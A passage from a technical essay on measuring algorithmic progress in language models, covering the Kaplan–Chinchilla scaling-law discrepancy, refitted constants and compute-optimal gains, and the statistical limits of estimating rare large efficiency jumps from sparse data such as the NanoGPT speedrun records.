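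*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, the table that stores a vector for each token, which holds about half of all parameters in a model with 20 million. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula as true, simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, and left out the embeddings. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. When they trained five tiny models, counting all parameters gave 0.49 and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. The two papers reach different attributions partly because they explain different exponents, Kaplan and colleagues' raw 0.88 and the 0.73 that remained after they adjusted for the oversized steps.

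### Deriving the gain

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The gain follows from it in four steps.

1. With C = 6ND, the number of tokens is C/(6N), so the loss at a fixed budget depends only on N.
2. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At the best split, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens lower the loss by the same amount.
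3. Solving for N gives N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).
4. Let R be the reducible loss, L − E. By step 2, the best split leaves a share β/(α+β) of R in the parameter term and α/(α+β) in the data term. The cheapest model with reducible loss R therefore has N′ = (A(α+β)/(βR))^(1/α) and D′ = (B(α+β)/(αR))^(1/β).

The compute-equivalent gain is ND/(N′D′).

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, the parameter term A/N^α is 0.061 and the data term B/D^β is 0.251, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Their sum R, the reducible loss, is 0.312, and most of it comes from a shortage of data. The split that reaches the same R with the least compute has a parameter term of 0.141 and a data term of 0.171.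 It would need 15 billion parameters, 1.18 trillion tokens and 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, a 2.98× gain in compute efficiency.

### The replication dispute

This calculation depends on constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found to be wrong. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point, and refitted the same formula. The published fit matched the data poorly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues had trained on 20 per parameter.

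One cause was rounding. The fitted β was 0.2849, and reporting it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at a hundred billion tokens. The other cause, which the original team confirmed, was that the fitting procedure stopped before it reached the best constants. This also explains their interval for the exponent of N, 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have needed around 600,000 training runs, and they had a few hundred. Besiroglu and colleagues' own 80% interval is about 50 times wider.

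The GPT-3 calculation gives a different answer with each set of constants.

| Constants | α | β | Cheapest model as good as GPT-3 | Tokens per parameter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 15 billion parameters, 1.18 trillion tokens | 79 | 2.98× |
| Published, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 20 billion parameters, 1.06 trillion tokens | 52 | 2.41× |
| Refitted | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens | 19 | 1.64× |

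Refitting cuts the estimated gain by more than half on a logarithmic scale, and rounding alone accounts for about a third of that drop. The refit is the better estimate because it agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods support. It is still imprecise, since Besiroglu and colleagues find that the best ratio for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. If that range also held at GPT-3's compute budget, the gain would be between 1.1× and 2.3×.

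The Chinchilla test doesn't settle which constants are right. Chinchilla's perplexity on WikiText-103 corresponds to a loss 0.08 below Gopher's, while the refitted formula predicts a difference of 0.03 and the rounded one 0.06. But both formulas describe loss on the training text, and the measured difference also includes any effects of the new optimizer and the possible leakage.

The advice to scale parameters and tokens together has held up better than the constants in the scaling formula. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) showed that the advice holds under sizable perturbations. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one set of runs, its error was about a sixth of the original's when extrapolating far beyond the fitted models, but on another set the two formulas had nearly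 equal errors.

### Why the gain grows with compute

The gain at any budget depends on how far the old split is from the best one. For moderate distances there is a simple approximation:

ln(gain) ≈ ((α + β)/2) × (ln(N/N*))²

N/N* is the factor by which the model is too large for its budget. GPT-3 was 3.3 times too large with the refitted constants and 7 times too large with the rounded ones, which is why the gain is so sensitive to the fit.

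The old rule makes model size N grow as C^0.73, while the best N grows as about C^0.5, so the model becomes more oversized as the compute budget C increases. The transformer's lead over the LSTM also grew with compute, but because its loss fell faster. Here both ways of splitting compute between parameters and data follow the same loss formula, with the same exponents α and β, and the old split moves further from the one that minimizes loss.

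Gundlach and colleagues used the rounded constants to calculate the gain for a developer who follows the old rule exactly. The two rules agree at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where both recommend roughly 180 million parameters, and diverge above and below that. The last column shows the gain calculated with the refitted constants.

| Training compute | Gain, rounded constants | Gain, refitted constants |
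|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7× | 2.3× |
| 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 11× | 5.4× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 46× | 17× |

The 3.7× in the second row is the figure in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress up to 2023. In their formula, the gain becomes nearly proportional to C^0.508 at very large compute budgets C. Under the old rule, the data term then makes up nearly all the reducible loss, and it falls only half as fast with compute as the loss of a well-balanced model.

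Ho and colleagues report that compute-optimal scaling improves efficiency by 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 and 4× for models the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. For each compute budget, they calculated the lowest loss that Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law predicts, then the compute at which Hoffmann and colleagues' law predicts the same loss. Different teams fitted the two laws to different text, so a difference between the fits can be mistaken for a difference in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by using one loss formula for both ways of splitting compute between model size and training data.

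### Which rule the laboratories followed

At GPT-3's compute budget, the old rule as Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct it calls for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had 1.7. Porian and colleagues write that the rule influenced GPT-3's size, and Ho and colleagues consider 1.7 close to its recommendation, but following it strictly would have produced a model about three times as large. The 11× gain is therefore measured against a model that nobody is known to have trained.

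The same calculation works for models whose parameter and training token counts are public. Each gain is the model's training compute divided by the least training compute that would give the same predicted loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gain, rounded | Gain, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.9× | 2.0× |
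| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 6.3× | 2.9× |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 3.6× | 1.7× |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 2.0× | 5.5× |

PaLM used eight times GPT-3's compute, yet the refitted gain is almost the same, because the two models had similar numbers of tokens per parameter. The steep growth in the previous table comes from applying the rule as written. In practice, developers seem to have usually trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever the model's size, a pattern Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed.

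The formula may understate the loss of the most oversized models. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because some had losses up to 70% above those of other runs with similar compute. Nobody has explained these high losses. If they reflect a real penalty for too little data, training MT-NLG wasted more compute than the table shows, and training a model that strictly followed the old rule would have wasted even more.

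Meta deliberately departed from the optimum in the opposite direction with Llama 3 8B. It trained the model on far more text than is compute-optimal because a small model is cheaper for users to run. Distance from the optimum therefore doesn't prove that a developer made a mistake. By the refitted formula, a 34-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute.

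Many models' training recipes are known only to the labs that built them. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their figure assumes developers moved from the old rule to the new one, and that they have no causal evidence of this. The assumption also affects the transformer's share of their total. They never trained a transformer under the old rule. Instead, they measured one with a balanced split and divided its extrapolated lead over the LSTM, about 1,300×, into 352× for the transformer and 3.7× for the rebalancing. If early transformers were better balanced than the old rule advised, part of the 3.7× should be credited to the transformer.

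### Compute-optimal scaling against three yardsticks

The gain from compute-optimal scaling is too small to stand out in the residuals of Ho and colleagues' regression. Moving GPT-3 to the best split between parameters and training data at the same compute would lower its predicted loss by 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the scaling-law constants used, while the regression typically misses a model's loss by about 0.22.

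The pooled estimate in Ho and colleagues' preprint is a halving time of 7.8 months. At that rate, a 3× gain equals about 12 months of progress, and the published range of 1.75× to 4× equals 6 to 16 months. With the refitted constants, GPT-3's gain equals about 6 months. Even if algorithms had halved the compute needed only every 24 months, a 4× gain would equal four years of progress, well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

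This conversion applies the regression's rate to a gain that the rate mostly excludes. Ho and colleagues' equation already includes N and D, so a better balance between them lowers the predicted loss even if the yearly terms stay the same. Comparisons at a fixed score do count this gain, because they are based only on total compute.

Whether compute-optimal scaling stands out from other innovations depends on the constants used to estimate its gain. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 3× is 3.4 standard deviations above the average of the seven component gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, and 3.7× is 4.3 above it. The refitted constants give 1.6×, which is only one standard deviation above the average and smaller than the 1.87× gain from moving normalization. The transformer's gain is well above all three estimates, at 7.2× in Ho and colleagues' preprint and 352× in Gundlach and colleagues'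 reconstruction.

### Does correcting a mistake count?

Developers who switched to the better split between model size and training data in 2022 saved compute, just as they would have by adopting a better optimizer. Most innovations also replace a choice that proved to be poor, so the errors Kaplan and colleagues made are not by themselves a reason to exclude compute-optimal scaling.

There are two better reasons for caution. First, the size of this gain depended on how wrong the earlier rule was. If Kaplan and colleagues had counted every parameter and shortened the warmup, the field might have had the right split in 2020, and nobody would have recorded a gain in 2022, even though language models would have been just as good. Second, a developer already at the best split can gain nothing more from rebalancing, whereas a new architecture has no such known limit. The 2022 gain is therefore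 a poor guide to how large the next one could be, although everyone may have other settings wrong too.

The other difficulty is whether to count the 2020 rule as a loss. If it led developers to build more oversized models than they otherwise would have, adopting it reduced efficiency, and the 2022 rule partly made up the loss. A list that includes the 2022 rule should then also include the 2020 rule, as a gain below 1×. The size of that entry depends on how developers would have split their budgets without the 2020 rule, which nobody has estimated.

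## What few observations can say about rare large gains

The transformer's gain is far above the seven component gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, while the gain from compute-optimal scaling is either ordinary or large, depending on the fitted constants. A forecaster also needs to know how often gains as large as the transformer's arrive, which depends on the tail of the distribution of gains. The literature has one clear observation in that tail, the transformer, and perhaps a second, compute-optimal scaling.

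### Hundreds of models, a few dozen innovations

Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to 231 language models, 103 of which were transformers. All 103 help estimate the slope of the trend, but they count as only one observation of how often an architecture like the transformer appears. Training another model with last year's methods adds data on the trend without adding an innovation. Gundlach and colleagues measured seven component changes. Adding the transformer, compute-optimal scaling, mixture-of-experts, tokenizers and data selection brings the list of innovations to only twelve, and the optimizers, attention variants and image networks in other studies might raise it to a few dozen.

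Ho and colleagues' main equation also assumes a constant rate of progress, so a sudden gain can appear in the fit only as extra slope or extra scatter. Suppose that models are spread evenly over eleven years and that one innovation makes every model after the midpoint 10× more efficient, a gain of 3.3 doublings. This step adds 1.5 × 3.3 / 11, or 0.45 doublings a year, to the slope of a least-squares line. If everything else brings one doubling a year, the fitted slope is 1.45 doublings a year, and the estimated halving time is 8 months instead of 12.

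The fitted slope absorbs part of the step, and the rest becomes scatter around the line, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the step, or 0.8 doublings. Published language models already scatter around their trend by a factor of about four in compute, or two doublings. Variances of independent sources add, so the total scatter is √(2² + 0.8²), or 2.2 doublings, a factor of 4.5. The increase from 4 to 4.5 is too small for the residuals to reveal a tenfold jump.

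### What resampling cannot produce

A bootstrap draws only from observed values, so the largest gain in a resample of the seven component gains can never exceed 1.87×, however many resamples we draw. It equals 1.87× in the 66% of resamples that include that value. The method works well for an average, which changes little when a few unusual values are missing from the sample, but poorly for a maximum, which depends entirely on those values.

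The number of resamples is a smaller problem. With Erdil and Besiroglu's 100 resamples, each 2.5% limit depends on only two or three draws, and about 8% of the time none of the 100 would fall beyond the true limit. Running 10,000 resamples would remove this noise with some extra computer time, but the data would still contain the same innovations.

### Counting jumps in eleven years

Ho and colleagues' data run from 2012 to 2023, and a simple count of the jumps in those eleven years needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance p of bringing a jump above some chosen size, independently of the other years. The chance of eleven years without a jump is then

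(1 − p)¹¹

This equals 5% when p is 23.8%. Eleven years without a jump are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a jump about every four years. The same reasoning gives limits on p after one or two jumps. The last column of the table converts each limit into the chance of at least one jump in the next five years.

| Jumps seen in eleven years | Yearly chance (95% limits) | Chance of a jump within five years |
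|---|---|---|
| None | up to 24% | up to 74% |
| One | 0.2% to 41% | 1% to 93% |
| Two | 2% to 52% | 11% to 97% |

When the count is zero, the interval has only an upper limit, so the whole 5% error probability is in one tail. In the other rows, 2.5% is in each tail.

Which row applies depends on the size of jump being considered. Using Ho and colleagues' published estimate of 9.6× for the transformer, there are no jumps above 20× and one above 5×. There are one or two above 2.5×, depending on the constants used in the estimate for compute-optimal scaling. It would take 59 years without a jump to bring the upper limit on the annual chance of one below 5%.

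If anything, these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the yearly chance stayed the same even though training budgets grew enormously. People also chose to study this period and jumps of this size knowing that the transformer had already been introduced.

### Estimating how fat the tail is

A count ignores how large the jumps were. To use that information, an analyst has to assume a shape for the tail, and the usual choice is a power law. Above some threshold x₀, the chance that a gain exceeds x is

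P(gain > x) = (x/x₀)^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly large gains become rare. Among gains above the threshold, one in ten is more than ten times the threshold if α is 1, compared with one in a thousand if α is 3. The distribution has no finite variance if α is 2 or below. If α is 1 or below, it also has no finite mean, so the average of past gains does not converge however many innovations one collects.

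The standard way to estimate α is the Hill estimator, named after the statistician Bruce Hill:

1. Sort the gains and take the k largest.
2. Use the next-largest gain as the threshold x₀.
3. Divide k by the sum of ln(x/x₀) over the k largest gains.

The standard error of the estimate of α is about α/√k, or 45% of the estimate when k = 5. A more exact 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 2.05 times the estimate, so an estimate of 2 is compatible with true values from 0.65 to 4.1. If α is 0.65, 22% of the gains above the threshold exceed ten times the threshold, compared with one in 12,000 if α is 4.1.

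If five tail observations give an estimated tail exponent of 2, a true exponent of 6 is implausible. An exponent of 6 would mean that only one tail gain in a million is at least ten times the threshold. But five observations cannot show whether the variance, or even the mean, is finite. Telling an exponent of 1 from an exponent of 2 with reasonable confidence takes about 16 tail gains. If only the top tenth of innovations belongs to the tail, that means about 160 innovations with comparable measurements, several times more than the literature offers. The analyst could get more tail observations by counting more of the ordinary gains as tail gains, but the estimate would then describe the ordinary gains.

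With k = 5, the estimator gives an exponent of 1.4 (interval 0.5 to 2.9) for the seven component gains plus the transformer at 9.6×. Without the transformer, the exponent is 3.3 (interval 1.1 to 6.8). The two intervals overlap from 1.1 to 2.9.

### Fitting curves to seven gains

The following illustration shows how little the data constrain the probability that the next innovation will bring a gain of 10× or more. It estimates this probability with two distributions, and none of its figures is a forecast. A lognormal distribution assumes that the logarithms of the gains follow a bell curve. A power law that starts at 1× has the exponent n/Σ ln(x), where n is the number of gains and x is the size of each gain.

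The inputs are the seven gains from Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, with "under 1.05×" entered as 1.05× and "about 1×" as 1×. The input for the transformer is either 9.6× or 77×, where 77× is their estimate for 2017 budgets.

| Gains in the fit | Lognormal, fit taken as exact | Lognormal, allowing for error in the fit | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven components | 4 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 8,000 |
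| Components and transformer (9.6×) | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Components and transformer (77×) | 15% | 18% | 5% |

The figure of 4 in 10¹⁷ is an artefact of treating the average and spread of seven numbers as exactly known, although a sample of seven can easily miss the true spread by a third. Replacing the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, the standard correction for small samples, raises the chance by a factor of about three trillion and brings it close to the power law's figure. An estimate from a fitted bell curve that makes a breakthrough a one-in-a-quadrillion event probably lacks this correction.

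After the correction, the choice of curve matters less than whether the transformer is included. Including it at 9.6× raises the chance by a factor of about 85 under the power law and about 250 under the corrected lognormal. Leaving it out assumes that it came from some process other than ordinary innovation, which is the point in dispute. Including it makes it one innovation in eight, which is implausibly frequent for a gain that large, and Gundlach and colleagues' list also omits many minor changes. If the transformer arrived among 99 ordinary gains of the same average size, the chance under the power law falls from 1.1% to about one in 4,000.

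The exponent is also uncertain. For the seven components alone, its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 7.3, which corresponds to a chance of a tenfold gain between 2.7% and one in 19 million.

Converting these figures into yearly chances shows that the fitting added little. If the field produced a hypothetical twenty innovations a year, a chance of one in 8,000 per innovation would mean a tenfold gain in 0.25% of years, and a chance of 1.1% would mean a tenfold gain in 19% of years. The count of one jump in eleven years was already consistent with yearly chances from 0.2% to 41%.

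### More records: the speedrunning model

One way to deal with a shortage of observations is to study a field that has many more of them. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game in the shortest time. They found that improvements in world records follow a power-law pattern. They then fitted a random-effects model, which gives each series its own parameters but assumes that all the parameters come from one shared distribution. This lets data from the other series inform the estimates for a series with few records.

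They judged the forecasts by their average squared error on improvements that the model had not seen. Their model clearly beat the forecast that no record would improve (p < 10⁻⁵). It also beat the best exponential moving average, which weights recent improvements most heavily, even though they chose that average with hindsight. The evidence for this second result is weak (p = 0.15), but their model used substantially less data. Their model also beat the forecast of no improvement on machine-learning benchmarks. They conclude that sudden large improvements in machine learning are unlikely but can't be ruled out.

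That conclusion is reasonable and close to what the counting limits already allow. Better forecasts of the next improvement are mostly evidence about typical improvements, since large ones are rare in any test set. Records on machine-learning benchmarks also rise when someone spends more on training, so a jump in a benchmark score need not come from better algorithms.

### The nanoGPT record list

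The NanoGPT speedrun avoids the second problem because it fixes the target loss and the hardware. Its public record list, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), has 41 records up to October 2025, which gives 40 steps between records. The table shows the ratio of each record time to the next, by period.

| Period | Steps | Total speed-up | Median step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
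| May to December 2024 | 16 | 12.6× | 1.11× | 1.47× |
| January to October 2025 | 24 | 1.56× | 1.012× | 1.08× |

The 40 steps do not come from one distribution. Contestants took the large and easy gains first, and within a year the typical step had shrunk from 11% to about 1%. Many later steps are also smaller than the effect of changes in how the organisers measured time. In 2025 the organisers re-timed record 21 twice, once after a rule change and once with newer software, and its time rose by 2.8%. Of the 24 steps that year, 19 were smaller than that. Records 22 to 25 probably missed the target loss slightly, at 3.281 instead of 3.28, but the organisers let them stand because they attributed the miss to a change they had made themselves.

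The record time kept falling in small steps for some time. METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, with a best time of 1.43 minutes, so the 36 records after October 2025 averaged a gain of 1.4% each. By late October 2026 the time to beat was 39.9 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then reported a run of 6.7 seconds, a single step of 6.0×. Brunborg notes that this exceeds all improvements since the start of 2025 combined, which is correct in ratios, since those improvements had cut the time by 5.4×.

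A forecaster who applied the Hill estimator to the 40 steps in October 2025, with k = 5, would have got an exponent of 5.8 with a standard error of 2.6. This implies a chance of about one in 100,000 that a given record would be a 6× step, with a 95% interval from one in 170 to one in two billion. More than 40 further records followed by May 2026, and at one in 170 the chance of at least one such step in 40 tries is about one in five. Brunborg's step was therefore practically impossible under the central estimate, but only somewhat unlikely at the high end of the interval. A bootstrap of the 40 steps would have given it zero probability.

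Brunborg's step should be counted as an algorithmic breakthrough only with caution. The figures are Brunborg's own. The method relies on "retrieval-augmented n-gram hints", where an n-gram is a run of a few consecutive tokens and retrieval means looking up stored material while predicting. Ho and colleagues left models that look up documents out of their regression because they expected them to scale differently, so by their rules this gain might not count. The gain is also measured in seconds rather than FLOP. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the ablation paper from Gundlach's team, found that the fall in training time over the contest closely tracks the fall in FLOP, with everything else contributing only about 1.1×. But it also warns that loading data and warming up the software may matter more as runs get shorter, and a 6.7-second run is very short.

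The step is modest when measured in years of progress. The contest's time had been halving about every nine months since the end of 2024, so a 6× gain equals about two years of progress at that pace. The transformer's gain equals roughly the same number of years at Ho and colleagues' rate.

### What a record list leaves out

Record lists include only successes, but *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), by three Yale students, also describes failures. The students tried a couple of dozen ideas, each in its own branch of code. About a third failed on a single test run, and most of the rest made training worse or no faster. The one idea that survived, a small correction to the attention layers, cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, a gain of 0.7%. The AI company Prime Intellect published logs of about 10,000 runs by AI agents that searched for speed-ups in the same contest. The agents tuned and combined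 known methods well, but they needed new human records to keep improving.

Leaving failures off the list has little effect on the estimated yearly chance of a large jump, because the jumps are listed however many failed runs came before them. It does affect the estimated chance per attempt, which is needed to predict how many more jumps a field would get from twice as many researchers. Omitting the ideas that gained nothing also makes the average gain on the list too high, so a large gain looks less exceptional than it was.

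The contest also favours ideas that work in short runs on small models. The Yale students found that optimizers that build up slow-moving averages did badly because a run lasts only about 1,440 steps, which is too short for them to warm up. They suspect that such optimizers might set records on the contest's longer track. An innovation with a large gain at large scale could fail in the same way and never appear on the list. METR raises a related worry that a trick that works in a model of 124 million parameters may do nothing at 100 billion. There is some evidence that gains shrink with size. Jordan and colleagues scaled the recipe of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched an older recipe at 2.5 times lower cost. At the original size, the two records set that day were 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the starting point. The two comparisons use different targets, so they only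 suggest a drop.

How contestants package their changes affects the tail most of all. In the contest's second track, for a model of 350 million parameters, the first step cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. This 11.9× gain is the largest on either list, but it contained no new idea, because it carried over at once everything the smaller track had accumulated. None of the next six steps exceeded 1.05×. The main track also has bundles, though smaller ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* splits one stretch of records into 16 separate changes and estimates that the most valuable saved about 4 seconds, less than 3% of a run. A tail fitted to record steps therefore partly reflects how people bundle their submissions, and published architectures like the transformer are bundles too.

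Larger gains also didn't consistently come from more original ideas. METR sorted the 77 records by originality, with help from an AI model, and found that shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21× of the total 31× gain. One of the largest steps, a 30% cut, came from adopting a newly released software library. The Muon optimizer, which METR classes as a breakthrough because developers later used it to train large language models such as Kimi K2, brought a 1.26× gain when it was introduced.

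Adding gains from a second contest, an older speedrun on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small labelled images, would help less than it seems. Jordan and colleagues credit that speedrun with several of Muon's design choices, so counting the gains from both contests as separate observations would count part of one innovation twice.

Record lists also have a gap that careful compiling cannot fix, because the leading AI companies rarely publish their methods. A large secret gain would enter the public data late, when someone else rediscovers it, or appear only as an unexplained improvement in the company's models. Large gains are therefore underrepresented in the published data, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

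### Borrowing from other fields

Another way to get more observations is to pool machine learning with older parts of computer science. The widest survey, by Sherry and Thompson (2021), covers more than 100 families of algorithms, where a family is the set of known methods for one problem, such as sorting. About half of the families barely improved over their history, while others improved enormously. For problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of families improved faster than computer hardware.

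Sherry and Thompson's data support the general picture of skewed gains, with many small and a few very large, but they do not easily give a yearly chance of a very large gain for language models. The size of a gain in their data depends on the size of the problem, much as the transformer's lead depends on compute. A sorting method that compares every pair of n items needs about n² steps, and a better one needs about n × log₂(n). The better method takes about 100× fewer steps when n is a thousand and 50,000× fewer when n is a million, so how fat the tail is depends on the chosen n.

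The families are also a selected group. Sherry and Thompson chose important ones, and people keep improving an algorithm partly because it is important. A family can stagnate because its best method is already close to a proven limit, as with sorting. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for training neural networks, so the half of the families that stagnated may be a poor guide to progress in training them.

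The pace of progress can also change within a single field. Ho and colleagues cite two studies of linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. Bixby (2012) found that better algorithms made one commercial solver more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, a halving time of about 8 months. Koch and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 and found a 9× gain, a halving time of about six years. For a harder version of the problem, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, the gain was 50×, a halving time of about three and a half years. A forecaster who extrapolated the 1988–1995 rate would have underestimated the later halving time for linear programming by a factor of almost nine.

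Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is closer to language modelling. Dorner (2021) found that the number of trials needed to reach a fixed level of skill halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. Those figures measure trials, not compute, so a method that needed fewer trials but used more compute on each one would count as a gain even if it saved no compute overall.

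### Forecasting without a known tail

There is a good argument that a stable central estimate is useful to planners whatever the tail looks like. The fitted trend already includes the transformer's gain, spread over the whole period. In Ho and colleagues' published version, the transformer supplied about 23% of the logarithmic gain over nine years, and the pooled halving time was 7.5 months. If the next nine years bring the same ordinary progress, the halving time will be about 9.7 months with no new transformer-sized jump and about 6.1 months with two. Both figures are far inside the published interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, so over a decade the number of such jumps matters less than the ordinary uncertainty about the trend.

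The central estimate is also less stable than the agreement between two methods suggests. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses speedrun data and GPT-2's original costs to estimate that, for a fixed loss and a small model, efficiency grew by 1.61× a year between 2019 and 2026. The ablation paper implies 1.58× a year between 2012 and 2023 at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the post calls suspiciously close. But the two methods give 6.8× and 2.9× for 2019 to 2023, the four years that both cover.

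A forecast that ignores rare jumps fails anyone whose decision depends on the average outcome or on the bad cases. Suppose that ordinary progress halves the compute needed every 8 months, and that each year also has a 5% chance of a tenfold jump, which is well within the limits for one jump in eleven years. After five years, there is a 77% chance that the gain is about 180× and a 23% chance that it is at least 1,800×. The median is the same as it would be without jumps, but the average is about 1,160×, more than six times higher. A company deciding how many chips to order can use the median, but a government that sets a legal compute threshold to catch models above some level of ability has to plan for the 23% chance of a jump. The data are too sparse to determine whether that chance should be 1% or 90%.
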